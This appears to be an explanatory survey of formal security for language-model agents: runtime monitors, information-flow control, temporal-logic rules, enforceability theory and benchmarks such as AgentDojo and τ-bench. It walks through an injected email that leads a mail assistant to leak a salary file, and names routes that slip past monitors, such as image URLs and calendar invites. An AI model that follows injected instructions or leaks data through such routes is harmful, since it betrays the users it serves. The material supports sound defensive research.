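# Formal security guarantees for AI agents: runtime verification, information-flow control, game theory and category theory

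## What a security guarantee for an AI agent consists of

A security guarantee for an AI agent is a mathematically proved limit on what the agent can do when an attacker writes part of the text it reads. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose and call tools to carry out a user's task, such as searching a mailbox or paying a bill. Anyone can write the mail and web pages an agent reads, so a hostile sentence in an email can lead to a leaked file or a bank transfer. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to limit that damage with older methods from computer security and theory. Runtime verification checks a run against a formal rule while it happens. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and who may receive it. Game theory models attackers who respond to a defence, and category theory models systems assembled from parts. Many of the resulting systems put a deterministic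 check between the model and the action and leave the model unchanged. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this design back to the 1970s.

### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. After a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. Each message has a role (system for the developer's standing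 instructions, user for the task, assistant for the model's output, tool for results), but the program joins all the messages into a single string before every query. The model has no direct access to resources such as a mailbox. The program can run or refuse each function call, and a defence outside the model acts at this point.

Suppose an office assistant has three tools, `read_mail`, `read_file` and `send_mail`, and a user asks it to summarise today's mail for the user's manager. In an ordinary run, the trace (the ordered record of tool calls and results) contains one call to `read_mail`, followed by one call to `send_mail` with the manager's address and the summary. Now suppose one of today's emails comes from an outsider and contains an instruction to open the salary file and forward it to the outsider's address. The result of `read_mail` brings that instruction into the conversation.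 If the model follows it, the next requests are `read_file` on the salary file and `send_mail` to the outsider. The assistant may well still send the manager the summary afterwards, and the user notices nothing.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the user's prompt and can simply plant text where the application will probably retrieve it, such as on a web page or in an email. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service and their own test applications, and compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

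Every call in the hostile run of the mail assistant uses a permission that the assistant holds. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority to serve the attacker. *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents from outside, distinguishes confinement from authorisation. Confinement means the agent's effects can leave its environment only through a monitored exit, and authorisation means deciding which effects to let out. A sandbox that forces all mail through one gateway achieves confinement, but the salary file still goes to the outsider unless the gateway has a rule against it.

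### Five parts

A security guarantee against prompt injection has five parts: a model of the system, a model of the attacker, a property, an enforcement mechanism and a theorem that links them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) specifies all five.

The system model is a mathematical description that leaves out most of the software. Costa and colleagues treat the language model as a function that takes a conversation and a list of tools and returns either a tool call or an answer. They treat each tool as a function that reads and changes a shared store of data. Dongol describes a narrower kind of agent, in which a trusted planner writes a fixed list of steps from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. The language model can deviate from that plan only in specified ways, such as inserting a call. This framework does not cover the plain loop, where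 the model picks every call, so Dongol's theorems would apply to the mail assistant only if it were rebuilt around a fixed plan.

The attacker model specifies what the attacker controls, sees and knows. Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker can tamper with anything the tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of certain calls, but that the user's message and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Narisetty and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the defence and can tune the attack against it. Dongol goes further and lets the attacker choose which texts the language model treats as instructions and at which steps it follows them. The proof therefore covers a model that follows malicious instructions in every email, so nobody has to estimate how often a particular model would follow those in a particular email. However, the attacker must fix these choices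 in advance, so the proof does not cover a model whose decision to follow an instruction depends on a secret or the monitor's last reply.

The property states what must never happen, or what must always hold. For the mail assistant, one candidate is that `send_mail` never runs with an address outside the company after `read_file` has opened the salary file. This is a safety property, because any violation occurs at a definite point in the trace and nothing later can undo it. A stricter candidate is that the contents of the salary file do not affect anything the outsider receives. This is a form of noninterference, which concerns pairs of runs. Dongol chooses relative security, which compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never follows untrusted text. Under this definition, a leak occurs only if the attacker can distinguish secret values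 that they could not also have distinguished from the reference agent.

The enforcement mechanism ensures that the property holds by allowing or denying each tool call. In Dongol's basic example, the mechanism keeps a set of permitted tools and removes some of them as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, a step he calls a fence.

Write *S* for the system, *M* for the mechanism, *A* for the set of attackers and *P* for a property of single runs. The theorem then has the form

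∀ a ∈ A, ∀ r ∈ Runs(S with M, a): r satisfies P

or in words: whatever an attacker in *A* does, every run that the guarded system can produce satisfies *P*. For noninterference or relative security the statement ranges over pairs of runs. Dongol's fence theorem concerns an attacker who sees the contents and order of the messages it receives but not their timing. Suppose the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never grants it back. Then every plan is relatively secure, provided that each injection amounts to a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed beforehand.

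In the mail assistant example, the monitor revokes `send_mail` when the assistant reads the day's mail. This keeps the salary file from being sent out, but it also stops the assistant from sending the manager a summary. The theorem doesn't account for this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the tool too. As Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure in this sense. A security proof therefore needs a separate measurement of whether the agent still does its job.

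### Two senses of soundness

A guarantee can be sound in two senses. In the logical sense, the theorem follows from the definitions of system, attacker and mechanism. Software can check this. Dongol wrote the whole theory in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. In the practical sense, the deployed system behaves as the model describes. Isabelle cannot check this because it has no access to the deployed system.

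In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) already required both a proof that the modelled system is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model before a computer could be certified as secure. Dongol lists seven assumptions that a runtime has to establish before his theorems apply to it. One is that showing the user a reply has no effect the attacker can observe. Suppose the mail assistant displays its summary in a window that loads images from the web. An injected instruction could put salary figures in the address of an image on the outsider's server. Loading the image would then send the figures to that server without any call to `send_mail`, even though the theorem remained true. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that a vulnerability in ChatGPT's macOS app allowed this kind of leak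 through an invisible image. Another assumption is that the attacker cannot write to any source that the model counts as trusted, which a trusted calendar violates if it accepts invitations from strangers.

Testing cannot establish that a system is secure. Anderson discussed "tiger teams" that had exposed weaknesses in commercial systems, including some supposedly modified for security. He noted that if a team found no flaw, the system's security would still be unknown, though every such team he knew of had found one so far.

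### The reference monitor and what it rests on

To protect shared computers from hostile users, Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every access a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. He required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it on every access, and that it be small enough that one can be sure its analysis and tests are complete. He then compared Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf, which violated the second requirement. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have violated the third, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to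 analyse completely.

For an agent, the natural place for the monitor is after the program receives a tool call and before it runs the call. Anderson's second requirement is now called complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among its design principles, and the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes the principle: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A perfect rule for `send_mail` would protect very little if the mail assistant also had a browser that bypassed the monitor.

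Least privilege, from the same list of principles, means that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Summarising mail does not require `read_file`, and without that tool the attack on the salary file fails at the first step, even if there is no rule about salaries. But the assistant's next task may well need a file. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a phone app's permissions can stay fixed because the app does a fixed set of things, whereas an agent's job changes with each sentence the user types. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a code repository, and the right policy allows the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody can know this policy before the request arrives, and deriving it reliably from ordinary language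 is still an open problem.

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the isolation layer, the policy, the monitor and, where a defence uses data labels, the machinery that handles them. Published lists can omit components that the guarantee depends on. *AGATE* (2026), which describes an agent monitor, includes the host components that intercept tool calls, deliver the user's approvals and protect the stored policy. It warns that leaving the rest of the agent's software off the list does not remove the dependence on those components. For the mail assistant, a bug in the code that passes tool calls to the monitor is as serious as a bug in the monitor itself.

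### Why the language model stays outside the trusted base

Christodorescu and colleagues think it unpromising to try to prove that the language model itself never follows a hostile instruction, and they doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a component. They point out that the same prompt can produce different outputs, and that a model that correctly refuses 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Attackers can also search efficiently for inputs that look harmless and still cause a violation.

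It is also hard to state what one would prove. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which attackers put commands into data fields, and the solution was to fix the structure of the query before inserting the data. Narisetty and colleagues observe that this solution depends on a grammar that separates commands from data, which natural language lacks. The specification "Ignore all instructions found in tool results" would not work either, because agents legitimately learn from such text how to use a tool or what a task involves. Training models to resist has reduced attacks but not solved the problem. Adaptive attackers have since broken twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks, most with success rates above 90%.

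*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore proposes to treat the model as an operating system treats an ordinary process. The security argument assumes nothing about the model's behaviour and should hold for any model, including one that makes mistakes or pursues aims of its own. The proof therefore remains valid when the model is replaced, but the user's protection depends on the policy. If the policy for the mail assistant lets it send anything to anyone at the company, the monitor will allow all such messages, and a proof that it enforces the policy correctly is no evidence that the user wanted them sent. A check on actions alone also misses harm done through the content of a message. An injected mail can make the assistant's summary false, and the check will still allow the summary because it goes to the right address.

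### AgentDojo

Most of the systems in this field are evaluated on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment built to measure both usefulness and resistance to injection. It simulates four applications, each with its own data, tools and suite of tasks. Each suite contains user tasks, which are ordinary requests such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals such as sending a security code to an outside address. Every possible pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same suite is one security case.

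| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (bookings) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later versions of the benchmark are larger, so results from different years do not always cover the same cases. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists 14 injection tasks for Workspace, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs in all.

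The environment places the attacker's text inside realistic content, such as the body of an email that the agent must read to do the user's task. After the run, ordinary code inspects the application's state. A utility function checks whether the agent solved the user's task, and a security function checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

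The tests produce three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attack achieves its goal. In the original tests, 2024 models solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases.

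These figures depend on how the tests are scored. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), the security check counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal with the required arguments, so an agent that sends the right secret to a mistyped address counts as having resisted. The same work tries seven attack texts on each pair and counts the pair as broken if any of them succeeds, which yields higher attack success rates than a single text would. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found cases where the injected text overwrites information that the user's task needs, such as the contents of the bill to pay. No agent could complete such a task, so the measured utility under attack is too low for every defence.

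The attacker in AgentDojo is also weaker than the one in Dongol's theorems. It supplies text for each placeholder in the environment but cannot choose how the model responds. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo to let others add attacks aimed at the defence under test.

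## How a runtime monitor decides, and which policies it can enforce

A runtime monitor reads the trace of an agent's tool calls one event at a time and checks it against a rule written beforehand. It needs no description of the program's internals. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) contrasts this with model checking, which examines every run a system could produce and therefore requires an exact model of the system. A monitor examines only the run it observes. This suits a program built around a language model, which *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) treats as an opaque component supervised by a monitor. A monitor that works from a stored log can find a breach afterwards, but to prevent one, it has to give its verdict before the program carries out the call.

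For example, a rule might forbid the mail assistant from sending mail to an outside address after it has read a confidential file, unless the user has approved that message.

### From a sentence to a formula

Before a monitor can check this rule, somebody must decide what counts as an event and which facts about each event the monitor receives. Three facts are enough here, each of them true or false at any given event:

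- `conf`: the event is the result of a `read_file` call on a file that the company lists as confidential.
- `out`: the event is a request to run `send_mail` with at least one recipient outside the company.
- `ok`: the user has approved exactly this message, and a trusted part of the program vouches for that.

The value of `ok` cannot come from the language model. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence that it is.

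Linear temporal logic extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators about the order of events. Some of them look back. "Once F" means that F holds now or held at some earlier event. "F since G" means that G held at some point and F has held at every event after it. With these operators the rule becomes

always ( (out ∧ once conf) → ok )

or in words: at every event, if the assistant asks to send mail outside and a confidential read has already happened, the user must have approved the message.

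### Updating the monitor

A monitor does not have to reread the whole trace to evaluate these operators, because each value depends only on the current event and the value one step earlier:

once F (now) = F (now), or once F (one event ago)

F since G (now) = G (now), or both F (now) and F since G (one event ago)

Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, used this recursion to generate monitors automatically for NASA's software developers. Their method numbers the formula and all its parts so that every formula has a lower number than its own parts. The generated program keeps two rows of bits, `pre` for the previous event and `now` for the current one. At each event it fills `now` from the highest number down, so the parts are ready before the whole. If `now[0]` is false it reports a violation, and it then copies `now` into `pre`. For the mail rule, the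 update at each event looks like this:

```
now[5] ← ok
now[4] ← conf
now[3] ← now[4] or pre[3]        (once conf)
now[2] ← out
now[1] ← now[2] and now[3]       (out ∧ once conf)
now[0] ← not now[1] or now[5]    (the rule at this event)
```

With formulas numbered 0 to m, the two rows take 2(m + 1) bits however long the run lasts, which is twelve bits here. The update reads only one value from the previous event, `pre[3]`, so a hand-written monitor for this rule could keep a single bit that records whether a confidential read has happened. The table shows that bit's value over six events.

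| Event | conf | out | ok | Stored bit afterwards | Rule at this event | Verdict on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `read_mail` returns the day's mail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | holds | undecided |
| 2. `send_mail` to an outside client | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | holds | undecided |
| 3. `read_file` returns the salary file | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | holds | undecided |
| 4. `send_mail` to an outside auditor, with the user's approval | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | holds | undecided |
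| 5. `send_mail` to the attacker, without approval | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fails | violated |
| 6. `send_mail` to the manager | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | holds | violated |

### Three verdicts

The last column uses the three verdicts of Bauer and colleagues. Temporal logic normally describes infinite runs, but a monitor has only the finite beginning of a run to check. The verdict is therefore "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. The mail rule can never reach "satisfied", because a later request could always break it. The rule "the assistant sends nothing until the user has confirmed the task" is violated if the assistant sends a mail before the confirmation. If the confirmation comes first, the rule is satisfied whatever happens afterwards, and the monitor can stop.

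Bauer and colleagues also show how to build a monitor that gives these verdicts for any formula of the logic, including formulas about the future. The construction starts with two automata over infinite sequences, one that accepts the runs satisfying the formula and one that accepts the runs violating it. An algorithm finds the states in each automaton from which an accepting infinite run can start. The monitor then follows the trace through both automata. If the trace leads to no such state in the first automaton, no continuation can satisfy the formula and the verdict is "violated". If this happens in the second, the verdict is "satisfied". Merging and minimising the two automata produces a single machine that gives each verdict at the earliest event that justifies it.

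In the worst case, the size of this machine is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Bauer and colleagues got much smaller monitors when they tried 97 formulas from a public collection of specification patterns. For 54 of them, the monitor had roughly as many states as the formula had symbols. For the other 43, the monitor had one state and always returned "undecided", because no finite trace could settle the formula either way.

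### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

A monitor that detects a violation can prevent it only if it can also intervene. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it observes only the steps of the current run and can only terminate that run. He defined a policy as any test on the whole set of runs that a program can produce, then identified three conditions that a policy must meet to be enforceable in this way. Because the mechanism checks one run at a time, the policy must be a condition that each run meets or fails by itself. Because a run may end at any moment, a run with an unacceptable beginning must violate the policy even if later steps would repair it. Finally, every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop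 a run can enforce only safety properties.

Schneider described these policies with security automata, which have states and permitted transitions. One of his example automata forbids sending any message after reading a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending a message. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and terminates the program if it attempts a step for which the current state has no transition. The mail monitor's stored bit distinguishes the same two states, and the exception for approved messages adds one more permitted transition.

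A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent the violation because stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's setting to account for this by distinguishing the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

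Terminating the whole agent is a drastic response to one bad request. Event 6 in the table is an ordinary mail to the manager, but the verdict is still "violated" because of the attempt at event 5. A monitor that blocked every call under that verdict would refuse this mail too. Ferrando therefore distinguishes attempts from completed effects. An audit log should record the attempt, while a gate in front of the tools needs to check only whether the current request is acceptable given what has already taken effect. Such a gate refuses event 5 and allows event 6. It must keep its stored bit after a refusal, because a reset would erase the record of the salary file and the attacker's mail would go out on the second try.

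Ferrando proves that such a gate keeps every sequence of completed effects within the policy under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the gate, decisions and effects must happen one after another, the gate must reject every request that would break the policy, and a rejection or monitor failure must block the call. The proof is by induction. The empty sequence complies, a refused call leaves the sequence unchanged, and a released call extends it only to another compliant sequence. The ordering condition matters for agents that run tools in parallel. If the gate approves an outside mail while `read_file` is still fetching the salary file, the mail may leave after the read has finished.

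### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) asked what a monitor gains if it can edit the stream of actions as well as cut it off. Their edit automaton can suppress an action that the program requests or insert an action into the output. They require enforcement to be sound, meaning that the output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that a run which already obeys the policy keeps its meaning. If transparency instead requires a valid run to stay identical, monitors that can only stop a run enforce exactly the computable safety properties that permit a program to do nothing.

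Edit automata can enforce more policies than monitors that can only stop a run, because they can withhold actions and release them later. For example, a company may require an audit-log entry for every external email, but its assistant always requests the email before the entry. Between the two requests, the run breaks the rule, although the next step would fix it. A monitor that can only stop the run would have to block the email. An edit automaton suppresses the email, lets the assistant continue as if it had been sent, and releases both actions only when the assistant requests the log entry.

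Ligatti and colleagues call the policies that this technique can enforce renewal properties. In a renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly if infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are rules about completed transactions, such as the audit log rule. The technique fails when the program needs a real response from outside. A monitor cannot send an email, wait for the reply, inspect what the program does with it and then take the email back. This is a serious restriction for agents, because the model usually reads the result of one call before choosing the next. A monitor can hold back an outgoing notification, but it has to let `read_file` run before the model can see the file.

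### Why "eventually" is out of reach

"The task is eventually finished" is a liveness property, which means that any finite run could still continue in a way that satisfies it. A monitor can return "satisfied" once the task is done, but it can never return "violated", because the assistant might still finish later. For a standing requirement over an endless series of requests, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", the monitor can never return either verdict, because a pending request might still be answered and a future one might not be. Bauer and colleagues have proposed splitting "undecided" into finer verdicts for such formulas. These may help someone reading a log, but they don't give a gate a definite point at which to intervene.

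Edit automata can formally enforce some liveness properties. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that any run that takes an action must eventually perform an audit. The automaton enforces this rule by withholding every action until the audit occurs. If the rule were instead "the task is eventually finished", the automaton would withhold the day's mail until the assistant had written its summary, which the assistant cannot do without the mail.

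A limit on steps turns the requirement into a safety property: the assistant must not make a fifty-first tool call before it finishes. A monitor can enforce this by refusing that call, but the task then stays unfinished. Schneider makes the same point with a seller who has taken a customer's money. An automaton can forbid every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

### Requirements that compare runs

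Information-flow policies fail Schneider's first condition because they cannot be judged one run at a time. Suppose the salary file contains either "high" or "low", and the assistant emails an outsider to propose a meeting at three or four o'clock. If all four combinations can occur, the time reveals nothing about the salary. In a second system, "high" always goes with three and "low" always goes with four, so the outsider can infer the salary from the time. Both of the second system's runs can also occur in the first, so any test of single runs that accepts the first system must also accept the second.

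Clarkson and Schneider later called requirements on sets of runs "hyperproperties". Noninterference and Dongol's relative security are both hyperproperties. A monitor that watches a single run can still guarantee a hyperproperty by enforcing a stricter safety property that implies it. Dongol's fence uses this approach. The monitor restricts each run separately, and his proof establishes the relation between runs. However, the stricter property also forbids runs that leak nothing. Schneider gives the extreme case of a policy that forbids every run.

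### Data values and deadlines

The formula for the mail rule hides a difficulty in `ok`. The user approves a message at one event, and the assistant asks to send it at a later one, perhaps after approving and sending several others. To express this inside the logic, the formula has to refer to individual messages:

always, for every message m: (send(m) ∧ outside(m) ∧ once conf) → once approve(m)

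This is a first-order formula because it quantifies over data values. One bit is no longer enough for its monitor, which has to keep an entry for each approved message, such as a fingerprint of the recipients, text and attachments, so its memory grows with the number of approvals. If the monitor serves several tasks at once, it also needs to record which task each approval belongs to. Otherwise, Ferrando warns, approval for one task can look like approval for another.

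How much a monitor must remember depends on the kind of condition it checks. Schneider gives the example of a variable that must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires storage with no fixed bound, but he expected the policies of real systems to need only modest amounts. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) identifies practical classes of conditions that apply arithmetic to data values and for which a finite summary of the past is always enough.

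Metric operators add time limits. If an approval expires after ten minutes, the monitor can store only the latest approval time for each message. If an approval must also be at least one minute old, so that the user has time to withdraw it, the monitor may need to store several approval times per message, because an older approval may expire before the newest one counts. Limits on future events cause a different problem. The timed logic of Bauer and colleagues uses clocks that measure the time until the next event of some kind, and a monitor cannot read such a clock in advance. Their monitor instead records the constraints on the clock and checks whether later events satisfy them.

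Ferrando shows that sending the monitor fewer events to save memory can change the meaning of a rule. For example, a rule might count an approval only if it came within the last six events. If the program stops forwarding diagnostic messages to the monitor, six events cover a longer stretch of the run, so an approval that would have expired still counts.

### A harmless mail blocked, a leak let through

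After event 3 in the table, the stored bit never returns to 0. If the assistant opens the salary file in the morning, the monitor will refuse an unapproved mail to a supplier in the afternoon, even one that says only that a meeting has moved. The monitor is applying the rule correctly, but the rule depends only on the order of calls, while the company cares whether salary figures are sent outside. The user could approve each such mail, but someone who has to approve dozens of harmless messages may well stop reading them.

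The operator "since" allows a more lenient rule. Let `clear` mark the event of the program starting a new conversation without the contents of earlier files. Replacing `once conf` with `(not clear) since conf` resets the stored bit to 0 at that event. This is safe only if nothing from the salary file survives elsewhere, for instance in notes the assistant saved for later. Unlike a pattern of events, labels attached to the data can follow such copies.

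Leaks get through when the facts given to the monitor do not cover what happened. Schneider warned that his automaton for "no send after a file read" works only if its definition of sending covers every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The mail assistant might have a calendar tool that can invite an outside guest to a meeting and put salary figures in the description. This is not a `send_mail` request, so `out` stays false. The salary table might also arrive as an attachment through `read_mail`. Then `conf` stays false, and the assistant can forward the table to anyone. In both cases the verdict stays "undecided", and the monitor's correctness proof is still valid.

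Ferrando states that a monitor can always be right only if the policy requires the same answer for any two traces the monitor cannot distinguish. For example, a monitor that observes only the address of a mail cannot distinguish a company staff list with an outside subscriber from one without. After the agent has read the salary file, the monitor must either refuse mail in both cases, which blocks a harmless mail, or allow it in both, which lets the salary figures leave the company. The monitor needs the list of subscribers to tell the two cases apart.

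## Runtime monitors built for language-model agents

Since 2025, several research groups have built monitors that sit between a language model and its tools. Some check only conditions on the current tool call, while others check temporal formulas over the whole run. A developer usually writes the policy, though in some systems a language model drafts it.

### Rules about single calls

Each rule in AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2026), combines a triggering event, a predicate over the current execution context and an enforcement action, as described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026). For the mail assistant, a developer could write a rule that triggers on every `send_mail` request, tests whether a recipient is outside the company and, if so, refuses the call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*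 (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that some AgentSpec rules take history into account, but that developers must still encode each multi-step policy afresh for each application.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), controls an agent's privileges with rules that each name a tool and state conditions on its arguments. The monitor refuses calls that the rules do not permit. For the summary task, the rules might allow `read_mail` and allow `send_mail` only to the manager's address. The monitor does not need a language model to check a call. Because the right privileges depend on the task, Progent can have a model draft the rules from the user's request.

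The timing of the draft matters. If the user asks the assistant to pay an attached bill, a model that drafts the rules before reading the bill cannot name the right payee, because the account number appears only there. If the model may revise the rules after reading it, whoever wrote the bill can influence them, and the monitor will correctly enforce a permission the attacker inserted.

Rules about single calls also miss attacks whose individual steps look harmless. STAC, a benchmark of 483 recorded chains of such steps, reports attack success rates above 90%.

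### Agent-C: temporal rules checked during generation

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a runtime monitor that enforces policies such as "identify the customer before opening an order". At each step, the monitor records the tool's name, arguments and output, and selected facts from the application's database. Developers write the policy in a small language that can require one tool call to come before or after another, or set a condition on every call to a tool.

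Agent-C translates the policy into first-order logic. In simplified form, the order rule becomes

∀ t, o: open_order(t, o) → ∃ t′ < t: identify(t′, owner(o))

or in words: if the agent opens order *o* at step *t*, an earlier step must have identified the customer as the owner of *o*. Before a call runs, Agent-C gives the policy, the record of the run and the proposed call to Z3, an automatic solver for logical constraints. If Z3 finds a continuation of the run that satisfies all three together, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards it.

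With open-weight models, Agent-C can discard only the bad call and let the model continue from the point before it. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C resends the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error message, which the model receives at its next step.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if some continuation of a trace could satisfy the policy, this is still true after Agent-C adds a call. This prevents any violation of the order rule. Under a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", however, the model might never make the second call. Agent-C then ends the run with an error marker, and the theorem about complete runs covers only runs without one. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the database between the check and the call.

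The tests used τ-bench, which simulates customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Conformance is the share of runs that obey the policy. Utility in this study is stricter than in AgentDojo because a run must both complete the task and obey the policy. The table gives percentages for ordinary tasks.

| Model | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
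|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

Kamath and colleagues encoded the AgentSpec rules themselves, and Wang, Poskitt and Sun might have encoded them better. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks per domain, in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as the details of another person's order. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 29.4% of the retail tasks. Under Agent-C, no model did so in either domain.

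### What full conformance leaves untested

Agent-C enforces the same policy that conformance is measured against, so the theorem predicts a score of 100%, and a lower score would have revealed a bug. The score does not measure usefulness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in every airline run but completed fewer than half of the tasks.

It also does not show that the formulas match the written policy. The retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formula for this rule accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so another rule or the refund tool must check this.

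For rules that require the customer's confirmation, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records an approval in the trace. The agent decides when to call it, so the theorem guarantees only that the call came before the sensitive action. A model that misreads the conversation or follows an injected instruction could record an approval the customer did not give.

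The adversarial tasks put the attack in the customer's messages, not in content the agent retrieves. Agent-C's theorem also holds when an injected instruction controls the model, but the tests do not measure how much harm such a model could do through permitted calls.

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail specification from the policy document. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the generated specification matched the handwritten version's 100% conformance and 42.1% utility. They compared the two only on ordinary tasks, which would not expose a missing rule that matters only under attack.

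### Temporal contracts

Xiao and colleagues built a monitor called ContrAgent, which expresses policies as contracts. A contract pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The monitor can therefore distinguish a violation by the agent from a failure of the service.

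Both parts are temporal formulas over deterministic facts about calls, results, permissions and counters. "No refund before a policy check" becomes

(¬refund until check) ∨ always ¬refund

where the second half covers runs without any refund. A language model can draft the formulas from a policy document. ContrAgent then translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. If a call would break a contract, the monitor blocks it by default and tells the model which step is missing. A developer can instead specify a substitute action or ask for a human decision.

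ContrAgent can also check some "eventually" requirements, because sessions end. For example, if a contract requires a confirmation after every refund, the monitor reminds the agent of any missing confirmation at the end of the session. If the agent still does not send it, the contract fails, but the refund has already gone out.

Xiao and colleagues measured how often the agent completed permitted tasks and avoided forbidden ones on SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures in seven customer-service domains. Without the procedure, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of permitted tasks and avoided 32% of forbidden ones. With the procedure in its prompt, it avoided 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones. Having a second model judge each call raised avoidance to 98% but cut completion to 24%. With the contracts, the agent completed 90% of permitted tasks and avoided 98%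 of forbidden ones. When a weaker model was used, avoidance fell to 45% with the prompt but stayed at 98% with the contracts.

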